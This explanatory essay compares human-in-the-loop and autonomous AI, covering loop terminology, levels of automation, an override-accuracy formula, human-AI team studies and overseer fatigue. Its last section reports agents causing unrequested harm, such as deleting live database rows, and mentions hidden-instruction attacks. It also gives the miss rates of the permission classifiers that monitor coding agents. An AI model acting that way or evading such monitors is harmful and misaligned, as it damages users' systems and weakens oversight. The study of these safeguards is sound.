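# Human-in-the-loop versus autonomous AI: augmenting people or delegating control

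## What it means to keep a person in the loop

"Human in the loop" usually means that an automated system cannot proceed past certain steps until a person acts or approves. With a human on the loop, the system proceeds by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, no person can intervene before the system's actions take effect. The loop is the cycle in which any controller, such as a helmsman or a thermostat, takes a reading, compares it with the target, acts, and takes another reading.

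The terms are decades old, but AI agents have made them relevant to ordinary office work. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser, a programming environment or a payment account, to take many steps towards a goal without a person dictating each one. It keeps going unless somebody has built in a checkpoint, where it stops so that a person can review or approve its actions.

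Companies that promise to keep people in the loop can mean quite different things. Axios, in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*, distinguished AI that assists a person, AI that hands control to a person at key moments, and AI whose finished work a person reviews. OpenAI's Operator, an early web-browsing agent, was the second kind. In a demonstration, it made dinner reservations and bought concert tickets, but switched to a "takeover mode" when it needed login or payment details. Someone who directs every request and someone who types in a card number can both be described as in the loop, but the first has far more control.

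### Aviation, weapons and machine learning

The phrase "human in the loop" is confusing partly because of its history. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces it to separate traditions in aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning, and the person is expected to do different things in each.

In aviation, automation does much of the flying, and the crew is there to prevent harm, so they have to follow the automation closely enough to take over when it fails. Similar jobs spread well beyond aviation. In *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983), the National Research Council described a growing number of operators with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, also use "out of the loop" in a psychological sense. An operator can sit at the controls with full authority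 to intervene and still be out of the loop because she has lost track of what the system is doing. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) examines one proposed remedy, automating only part of a task so that the operator stays involved.

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorts robotic weapons into three groups by their level of human involvement. An in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force only with a human command. An on-the-loop weapon does both under an operator who can override it, and an out-of-the-loop weapon does both with no human input. The US Department of Defense made similar distinctions under different names that year in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. As Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) explains, the Pentagon's "semi-autonomous"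 weapons have a person in the loop and its "human-supervised autonomous" weapons have a person on the loop. The Pentagon's broader "autonomous" category includes both supervised and unsupervised weapons.

Human Rights Watch counts a weapon as fully autonomous, even with a person formally on the loop, if supervision is so limited that the person is effectively out of the loop. The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Human Rights Watch asked whether one operator managing a dozen weapons could meet that standard. The same question applies to one engineer managing a dozen coding agents. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) finds that there is still no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

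Military planners also use the terms to describe how they expect people's roles to change. In its *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009), the US Air Force expected people to move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where they would be "monitoring the execution of certain decisions", as quoted in Computerwoche's *U.S. Air Force foretells drone that can make attack decisions*. Colonel Brandon Baker, who directed the service's work on remotely piloted aircraft, gave an example in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Keeping the Human Involved*. He wanted a pilot to be in charge of a fleet of small, largely autonomous drones instead of controlling one aircraft, with a person still making the decisions about airstrikes. The pilot would therefore be on the loop for flying but in the loop for airstrikes.

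The US military's targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon revised in April 2026, uses a more demanding definition. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine defines in-the-loop systems as ones "in which a human initiates actions", and the planners foresee a shift to systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. Initiating an attack involves more than approving one, because the person picks the moment instead of only answering yes or no to a machine's proposal.

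Machine-learning engineers mostly want the person in the loop to provide data. People label images, correct predictions and score a chatbot's answers, and developers train the next version on the results. A contractor who scores answers is in the loop in this sense, even though she cannot stop any answer from reaching a user.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that these roles have now converged on whoever is using an agent. For example, when a programmer's coding agent asks permission to delete some files, she is supposed to catch any mistake, her click authorises the deletion, and the agent's developer may use that click as training data. She is meant to act as a safeguard while also trying to finish her own work by a deadline.

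### Levels of automation

Engineers needed finer distinctions than in and out of the loop quite early. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what "men are best at" and what "machines are best at", as The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* recounts. Such a list encourages a designer to give each task wholly to one or the other. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied undersea vehicles with sensors and mechanical arms. Dividing tasks this way made little sense for these vehicles, because a remote operator could steer every movement or leave stretches of the job to a computer. They proposed a scale of ten levels of automation, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, restated in roughly the form below. The right-hand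 column, which is not part of the scale, matches each level to a loop position.

| Level | What the computer does | Where the person stands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts | In the loop |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | In the loop |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | Suggests one option | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | In the loop |
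| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | On the loop |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Out of the loop for that action |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Out of the loop |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | Out of the loop |

The step from level 5 to level 6 probably matters most, although it looks small. At level 5 the machine stops if the person is absent or distracted, whereas at level 6 it carries on without her. Level 7 is harder to place than the table suggests, because its place depends largely on what counts as one action. If an agent reports every file it edits, a person who reads the reports can stop it before the tenth file, so she is on the loop for the job as a whole. If it reports a bank transfer after sending it, she can no longer stop the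 transfer.

A single number also can't show that a system automates some functions more than others, as Baker's drones do. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore set separate levels of automation for gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A car's navigation app gathers traffic data and works out routes without the driver's help, so it rates high on the first two functions. It suggests a route, which is about level 4 for deciding, but it doesn't drive the car, so it is at level 1 for acting. A driverless taxi rates high on all four. The researchers offer the model as a way to choose which functions to automate and how far. They add that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, so whoever sets the levels also shapes the work left for people.

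### Four things to keep or give away

The four functions fit an operator at a console, who repeats the cycle many times an hour. For longer work, it helps to divide control into choosing the goal, planning how to reach it, executing the plan, and accepting the result. The principal is the party whose goals the work should serve. For each of these four parts, the principal can keep control, hand it to a delegate (a person or system that decides on the principal's behalf), or hand it over with a checkpoint.

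Augmentation is the use of AI to make a person better at work she still directs. Delegation is handing an AI system a task and some authority to decide how to do it. A person who delegates usually gives up some direct control. Direct control is the power to decide or veto individual steps, which is different from setting goals or owning the results. For example, someone who hires an architect gives up most direct control over the drawings but still gets the house she asked for, or at least keeps the right to refuse it.

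Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, follow earlier work by Natarajan and colleagues in distinguishing two kinds of system. In "AI-in-the-loop" systems, a person decides and AI supplies analysis or advice. In "human-in-the-loop" systems, AI drives the process and people step in selectively, as validators or to handle exceptions. Under that usage, keeping a human in the loop is already a form of delegation. They also point out that the concern shifts from a person misreading the AI's advice or relying on it too much to the AI's own actions when it drives the process.

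A small research project shows the difference. Suppose an epidemiologist wants to know whether a city's ban on older diesel cars reduced asthma admissions among children. She has weekly hospital counts for the city and for thirty other towns.

She first works with an AI assistant. She sets the goal, though the assistant may suggest a more precise version of the question. For the plan, she asks how to test it, and the assistant lists a few methods and recommends comparing the city with similar towns. She agrees, looks through the towns it suggests and removes one because she knows its children's ward closed that year. During execution the assistant writes the code, but she runs each piece, checks the output and notices that a month of data is missing. At the end she decides whether to believe the estimate and puts her name to it. She holds all four parts, and on the ten-level scale the assistant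 reaches about level 4 for deciding and about level 5 for acting, since nothing runs until she runs it.

Now she gives the same job to an AI agent one evening, with access to the data, and asks for a draft report by morning. Overnight the agent searches earlier studies, selects the comparison towns and runs an analysis. The first statistical model fits badly, so the agent tries six more, keeps one and drafts eight pages. The agent does all the planning and execution. The goal is still mostly hers, but she typed "asthma admissions", and while she slept the agent took this to mean emergency admissions of patients of any age. The town with the closed ward is still in the comparison, because the data doesn't record the closure.

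She also decides whether to accept the result, but this is harder here. When she worked with the assistant, she knew why each town was included by the time she saw the estimate. Now she has a fluent draft and a long log, and she would have to reopen the plan to judge the draft properly. If she skims the draft and signs, her control over acceptance is only nominal.

The same agent could be set up in other ways. A checkpoint after the plan would put her back in the loop for planning, and she would probably strike out the town with the closed ward, but a plan ready at one in the morning would have to wait until she got up. A live log and a stop button would put her on the loop while she was awake to read the log. If her department set the agent to publish a new estimate on its website every week without review, she would be out of the loop and would control only one of the four parts, the goal.

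### The dispute

Hardly anyone wants a person involved in every AI decision, or in none. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in remarks reported by Axios that he had never heard anyone argue that AI should decide on nuclear launches, or that it shouldn't intercept incoming missiles when there is no time to ask a person. For the many cases in between, some people want AI to be assistive, meaning that it only helps people and never replaces them or acts alone (some writers call this tool AI). Failing that, they want it to need a person's approval. One reason is safety. Agents can do damaging or irreversible things, and because they are built to be flexible, nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong. Mitchell and colleagues therefore argue that someone has to assess an agent while it runs. Another reason is responsibility. Human Rights Watch argues that if a fully autonomous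 weapon killed unlawfully, it would be hard and arguably unfair to hold the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer liable, and impossible to punish the robot. The epidemiologist has a milder version of this problem when a colleague asks why that town is in her comparison. A third reason is the value of the work itself. Exercising judgement is a large part of what makes research, medicine or engineering worth doing, and a person who only signs things off has lost that even if the results are just as good. Better AI might resolve the safety concern, but it's hard to see how it could resolve this one.

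Critics of human checks say they are slow, costly and often ineffective. An agent that stops for approval sits idle until somebody answers, and Cheng and Cheng, who favour selective checks, concede that continuous human intervention would cancel the efficiency gains of automation. A person with the final say may also fail to use it. According to the column in The Straits Times, AI works too fast for much real-time control, and people tend to trust machines even after a warning. When something then goes wrong, the blame falls on whoever clicked "approve", a position that the scholar Madeleine Clare Elish calls the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The person's judgement isn't obviously better than the AI's, either. Stefano Soatto, a computer scientist at UCLA and Amazon Web Services, told Axios that "not all humans are trustworthy". These critics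 want people to choose the goals and answer for the results, but give up direct control over most of the steps in between. Some also argue that a society that confines itself to assistive AI forgoes much of what autonomous AI could produce.

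## When a person checking an AI improves the result

A person checking an AI's answers improves accuracy only if she fixes more mistakes than she introduces by overruling correct answers, which gets harder as the AI gets better.

### The override formula

Suppose every answer is simply right or wrong, and the AI is right with probability *a*. The reviewer corrects a wrong answer with probability *d* and spoils a right one with probability *f*. The final answer is right if the AI was right and she left it alone, or if the AI was wrong and she fixed it:

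team accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d*

Without her, accuracy would be *a*. Subtracting that leaves (1 − *a*)*d* − *af*, the share of answers she corrects minus the share she spoils. This is positive only if

*d*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

The left side describes the reviewer, and the right side is the AI's odds of being right.

A reviewer who corrects half of an AI's wrong answers and spoils a tenth of its right ones has a *d*/*f* of 5. If the AI is right 70% of the time, then in every 100 answers she corrects 15 of the 30 wrong ones and spoils 7 of the 70 right ones, and accuracy rises to 78%. If the AI is right 90% of the time, she corrects 5 and spoils 9, and accuracy falls to 86%. Her skill is the same in both cases, but the more accurate AI gives her fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. Her review raises accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 83% of the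 time.

These numbers are only an illustration. *d* and *f* would probably change with the AI, since a better system's remaining errors may be harder to spot and people may overrule it less. The formula also counts every error equally, though some errors often do more harm than others. Suppose the 90% system screens bank transfers, and a reviewer stops five frauds it missed but blocks nine honest payments. Her review lowers overall accuracy, but it is still worth having if a missed fraud costs at least twice as much as a blocked payment.

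### Beating the person and beating both

The formula compares the team with the AI alone. Many studies instead compare the team with the person alone, who is usually easier to beat. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) use "human augmentation" for a combination that beats the person and "synergy" for one that beats both the person and the AI. Beating the person is a reasonable standard where law or ethics rules out full automation. Otherwise, a team that beats the person but not the AI is a worse choice than the AI alone, at least on what the study measured.

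A meta-analysis pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each effect size is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores, which puts results from very different tasks on one scale. On average, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.64. They did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), a small but statistically significant loss.

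Results varied a lot around this average. When people chose among fixed options, such as whether an image was fake, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, with an effect size of −0.27. They did better than either alone when the task was to create something open-ended, such as a text or a picture, with an effect size of 0.19. Only 34 effect sizes came from creative tasks, so that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. The researchers guess that creative work mixes insight, which people are good at, with routine filling-in, which AI can do.

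Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered even more. When the person was better, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Two tasks from one research team show this contrast. They used the same interface and pool of participants, and the AI was equally accurate in both. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73% and the two together 90%. By the formula, to improve on the AI in either task, people had to correct its wrong answers at more than 2.7 times the rate at which they spoiled its right ones. They did so for birds but not for hotel reviews. Malone's explanation, in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, is that someone who is better at a task is probably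 also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. The meta-analysis therefore provides evidence mostly about people accepting or overruling AI advice, and much less about other ways to combine people and AI.

### Studies with newer AI

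Most of the experiments in the 2024 paper predate current chatbots, and there was some reason to expect better results from later experiments. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023, it was no longer detectable that a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone.

Newer studies haven't confirmed this. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text and images, and by 26 October 2026 had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI outperformed people alone by an effect size of 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, combinations did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35, or by 0.20 without outlying experiments. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled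 different parts of the task, although the researchers call such comparisons exploratory. AI agents found, read and coded the papers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

#### Medical diagnosis

Medicine has some of the best evidence, because many studies report scores for the clinician alone, the AI alone and the two together. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Physicians with a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

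Organising the collaboration better may help. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, the clinician and the AI assessed each case independently, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians who worked this way averaged 82% to 85% accuracy, against 75% with their usual resources. The AI alone scored 90%, though its lead over the teams wasn't statistically significant. The trial therefore doesn't show that clinicians reduced the AI's accuracy, but it gives no sign that they improved it.

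Two papers from 2026 give enough detail to calculate *d* and *f* for real doctors. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports on 46 physicians who answered dermatology questions alone and then again after seeing an AI's answer and its sources. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reanalyses seven clinical studies that followed the same order. The table shows the dermatology study and four of the seven. Its last four columns and the AI's own accuracy in dermatology were calculated from the published counts.

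| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together | Wrong AI answers corrected (*d*) | Right AI answers spoiled (*f*) | *d*/*f* | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal lesions (Campagner and colleagues) | 77% | 73% | 80% | 42% | 5.5% | 7.6 | 2.7 |
| Ulcerative colitis (Campagner and colleagues) | 83% | 80% | 84% | 63% | 10% | 6.1 | 4.0 |
| Knee scans (Campagner and colleagues) | 76% | 80% | 77% | 66% | 20% | 3.3 | 4.1 |
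| Heart traces (Campagner and colleagues) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 29% | 17% | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Dermatology questions (Chanda and colleagues) | 71% | 88% | 83% | 34% | 10% | 3.2 | 7.0 |

The radiologists who read the knee scans caught two-thirds of the AI's errors, a much larger share than the doctors who looked at colorectal lesions. But they also overruled one in five of the AI's correct answers, which made the final readings less accurate than the AI's alone. A hospital that counted only the AI errors its doctors caught would conclude that the radiologists were the better reviewers.

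In dermatology, the AI improved the results of 37 of the 46 physicians and worsened those of one. However, the physicians corrected only 31 of its 92 wrong answers, and their final answers were wrong on 67 of the 644 questions it had got right. They were also far less likely to reject a wrong answer when they thought its sources supported it, although this finding is based on only 48 decisions.

In three of the seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues examined, doctors using AI outperformed both doctors alone and the AI alone. These were the only three in which the doctors were more accurate than the AI to begin with, as the 2024 meta-analysis would lead us to expect. In several of the seven, including those on knee scans, heart traces and ulcerative colitis, the researchers simulated the AI's answers, so the results are better evidence of how doctors respond to advice than of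 how any particular product performs.

#### Forecasting

People and AI are now nearly equal at forecasting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that the best systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on its questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores came from July 2024, from people who worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objection is fair. In September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports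 that in a separate Metaculus series with live professionals, ten professionals finished ahead of the ten best bots by a margin that could easily be due to chance. The professionals' lead fell from about 20 points in spring 2025 to 0.26 in summer 2026.

Because a forecast is a probability, a person can move part of the way from one forecast towards another instead of simply accepting or overruling it. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, work out when this helps. Suppose a betting market puts the chance of an interest-rate cut at 70% and an AI model puts it at 55%. A blend adds a fraction of the disagreement to the market's figure. If *A* is the average squared disagreement and *M* is the average of the disagreement multiplied by the market's error, the best blend reduces the average squared error by *M*²/*A*. The reduction is zero only when the disagreement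 carries no information about which way the market is wrong. A less accurate forecaster can therefore still improve a more accurate one's forecasts, as long as her disagreements tend to correct the other's errors.

In a test on 4,974 questions, the best model's error was 25% higher than that of the existing forecasts, which came from markets, crowds and statistical models. Blending the AI models' forecasts into the existing ones, with weights learned from earlier questions, still cut the error by 3.35%. The benefit fell by about half when the model was given the existing forecast before making its own, presumably because its forecast then added less new information. The AI was less accurate than the existing forecasts here, but the same algebra applies when a person is less accurate than the AI.

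Having a person check an AI doesn't guarantee a better result. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, a draft by Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), 346 managers, three investors and a range of AI models predicted which of 30 Kickstarter projects would raise the most money. The best model ranked about 79% of project pairs correctly, compared with about 60% for the best person. None of the calculated human-AI combinations beat the best model, perhaps because the people knew too little that the model had missed.

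There is good evidence that AI assistants make human forecasters more accurate (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025, *AI-augmented predictions*). It is less clear whether top forecasters now add anything to the top AI systems. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment argues for using both. This is plausible because the two are so close in accuracy, but contests that score people against bots can't show whether combining them improves accuracy.

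### Human-computer chess

The most famous success for human-machine teams comes from chess. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. Kasparov said the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculation. In 2005, an online "freestyle" tournament allowed any mixture of people and machines, and two American amateurs with three computers finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers to win it. The amateurs were much weaker players, but at the time they could make up for that by choosing well which positions to search more deeply and getting more out of their machines.

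A person checking a chess program probably no longer improves its play in ordinary timed games. Programs have become much stronger since 2005, and someone who overrules one today will usually make the move worse. If a program finds the best move in 99 positions out of 100, a player has to correct its bad moves at more than 99 times the rate at which she spoils its good ones. People may still contribute in correspondence chess, where they have days for each move and can use programs to explore the lines they choose. But nearly all of these games end in draws at the top level, so any contribution is hard to see in the results.

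A human reviewer also has unusually little to add in chess, because everything that matters is on the board and available to the program.

### What laboratory tasks leave out

Defenders of human review can say the same about most of the experiments above. A doctor and an AI that read the same written case have the same facts, whereas at work the doctor may have met the patient. The epidemiologist who removed a town from her comparison because its children's ward had closed knew one thing that wasn't in the data. She didn't need to be better than the AI at choosing towns to act on it, and she could leave the AI's other choices alone, so her *f* was close to zero. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that may predict very well whether someone will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula.

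This is a good reply, and the experiments don't refute it. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments they pooled may not resemble real workplaces, and that they had to exclude tasks that a person or an AI can do only with the other's help. But the reply justifies overruling the AI because of a specific fact, and in real work it can be hard to tell such a fact from a hunch. To improve the result, the reviewer has to find real broken legs more often than she imagines them. Someone who knows a relevant fact could also give it to the AI at the start, although the epidemiologist might not have thought of the ward until she saw that town on the list.

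Rare cases are a weaker reason to have a person check an AI than they seem, since a case that is unusual for the AI may be just as unusual for the person. According to *Confirmation bias*, Liu and colleagues found in 2021 that human-AI teams didn't beat the AI alone on three tasks, even when the examples differed from those the AI had trained on. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) offers similar evidence from five junior specialists, whose unaided accuracy was least stable for the rarest diseases and became more stable with the AI's help. That is a small sample, and experienced doctors might do better.

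When rare errors can be disastrous, the severity of errors matters more than their number. Suppose an AI makes ten dangerous mistakes in 10,000 cases, and a reviewer catches five of them but introduces about a hundred minor ones by overruling 1% of the AI's right answers. Average accuracy falls by almost a percentage point, but the reviewer still reduces total harm if a dangerous mistake does more than 20 times as much harm as a minor one, as it easily could in medicine or aviation. Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar case for keeping people involved in high-stakes work even when the AI is more accurate on average, provided those people actually reduce the dangerous errors.

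The formula assumes that there is a right answer, so it fits less well when a decision depends on values. If one treatment offers a longer life and another a more comfortable one, the right choice depends on which the patient prefers. An AI that doesn't know her preference can't reliably choose for her, however good it is at diagnosis. This is a strong reason for the decision to be made by her or someone who knows her wishes. It doesn't give the radiologist special authority over factual questions, such as whether a ligament is torn.

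The experiments may also underrate reviewers by giving them little chance to improve. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reviewed all 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most of the studies lacked features that help people learn, such as feedback on whether their decisions were right. The human–AI combination did somewhat better in studies that gave this feedback, though the evidence is tentative. Many real reviewers don't get this feedback either. For example, a loan officer who overrules an AI to reject an applicant never learns whether that applicant would have repaid.

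## Fatigue, inattention and loss of skill in human overseers

The override formula treats a reviewer's ability to catch errors as fixed, but checking a machine's work can weaken that ability. Her attention may drift within half an hour. She may stop reading what she approves after a few dozen approvals, and after some years of leaving the job to the machine, she may forget how to do it.

### Watching for rare events

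In 1943, the British air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025), he recreated the operators' working conditions in a laboratory. Observers watched a pointer move round a plain white background like a clock hand, and had to report the rare occasions when it made a double jump. Their detection rate fell steeply in the first 30 minutes of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

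An observer who starts missing double jumps may have become worse at telling them from single ones, or she may see them as well as before but want to be surer before she reports one. Researchers try to separate these explanations by counting false alarms. Detections fall in both cases, but a matching drop in false alarms suggests that she has become more reluctant to report. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace a disagreement over the two explanations back to 1963. They add that an observer may stop looking for a while, which is hard to tell apart from the other two in the results. Hemmerich and colleagues cite recent studies that point to reluctance and lapses of attention more than to weaker perception.

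In an experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report when one disk was slightly larger than the rest. The experimenters varied how often larger disks appeared, from 2% of rows to 36%, and people missed a larger share of them when they were rarer. Similarly, a person reviewing an AI's work may well miss a larger share of its mistakes when it makes fewer of them.

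Reading an agent's work is more varied than watching a pointer, so half an hour isn't a firm limit for office work. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, treated it as a limit for operators in automated industrial plants. She concluded that people can't reliably watch for unlikely faults and that automatic alarms have to do it, but someone then has to notice when the alarms fail. Some plants tried to keep operators attentive by making them keep a log, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

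### Accepting the machine's suggestion

An alert reviewer can still miss an error because she trusts the machine that made it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Parasuraman and Riley describe overreliance as a misuse of automation that can lead people to monitor and decide badly.

The reviewer stops weighing the evidence and looks for signs that the answer is probably fine. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took fluent prose or citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced programmers who oversee coding agents use similar shortcuts, assuming that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests.

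To measure automation bias, researchers need to know what a person would have answered without the AI, as Chanda and colleagues did in their dermatology study. Not all of the AI errors that physicians accepted in that study were due to bias, since a physician who doesn't know the answer has little reason to reject the AI's. The clearest cases of bias are those in which someone had the right answer and switched to the AI's wrong one.

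Relying on an AI that is usually right can also be sensible. The AI's advice made most of these physicians more accurate, though they would have done better still if they had doubted it more when it was wrong.

### Approving by habit

A coding agent that asks permission for each command may interrupt a programmer dozens or hundreds of times a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people keep clicking "approve" but stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

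Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 97% of requests for permission to take a single action but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. About 62% of users had at some point either switched off the permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system.

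A 97% approval rate is compatible with careful review. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. Users may also reject a plan they consider safe because they prefer another approach. The 39% figure does suggest that people still read and disagree when an agent gives them something substantial to judge.

Overseers sometimes choose to pay less attention. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, participants said they checked less when the stakes seemed low, when they were short of time or when they trusted the AI. One felt that people who didn't use AI would fall behind those who did. Others didn't notice at the time that their oversight had slipped. Participants also described staying busy with the AI without really thinking about the content, so a count of clicks or messages is poor evidence of oversight.

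#### Anthropic's experiment

A better test is to plant a dangerous request and see who approves it. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous could run even if the tester approved it.

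According to Anthropic's figures, the testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Claude Code's "auto mode", in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If these testers had checked every command alongside the classifier, they would have caught six more than the 937 it caught alone, raising the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

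Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who met it after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue probably explains part of the difference. But each tester met only one dangerous command, so nobody was tested both fresh and tired, and people who click quickly may be more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt. Fatigue can't explain most of the failures, because testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

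They also had less reason to be careful than a programmer at work. The code wasn't theirs, and some may have guessed that a test environment held nothing worth protecting. Someone whose company's database was at risk would probably catch more, though it's hard to guess how much. The classifier's 89% has to be weighed against the share of harmless commands it blocked, since blocking everything would have scored 100%. Even so, it would take a big difference in motivation to close the gap between 13.6% and 89%.

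#### The comparison of real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, drawn from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model graded each session for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. It found such harm in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

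The two groups may not be comparable. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the feature as a research preview in March, and it became generally available only on 10 July. Most people who used it in May and June had therefore probably chosen it, or worked for an employer that had. They may have been more skilled than other users or had safer work. But they may also have given auto mode longer and riskier jobs, in which case the comparison understates its advantage.

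Looking only at flagged sessions can also make one mode seem safer when both are equally safe. Suppose each mode had 1,000 sessions, six of them seriously harmful, and the safety systems flagged all six in both. If they flagged 95 manual sessions in total but 250 auto-mode sessions, perhaps because blocked commands made a session more likely to be flagged, the harm rates among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%. There is no sign that this happened, but the published percentages can't rule it out.

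When Anthropic released these results, it was justifying an upcoming change that would make auto mode the default on most of its individual and team plans. It promotes the feature as a way to let its models work alone for longer. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that asking people to approve every few steps doesn't keep them safe, but noted that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim to have largely stopped attacks that hide malicious instructions in material an agent reads. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous cases and found that it missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped, compared with the 17% Anthropic had reported for ordinary use. They attributed the gap to the different cases.

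Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. This is consistent with its experiment, because people can review a few important changes much better than hundreds of routine ones.

### Overseeing several agents at once

A person running several agents can easily have too much to do, whereas Mackworth's observers had too little. She has to remember what each agent is working on, catch up on its progress whenever it needs her input, and judge its work before the next one interrupts. She has less time for each agent and may approve something because she has lost track of why it matters.

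Most of the evidence on fatigue comes from asking workers how they feel. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, March 2026) reported on a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) survey of 1,488 full-time US workers. Of those who used AI, 14% said they had at some point experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing it beyond their cognitive capacity (Axios, *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, 2026). Workers who used multiple tools or oversaw multiple agents were most at risk.

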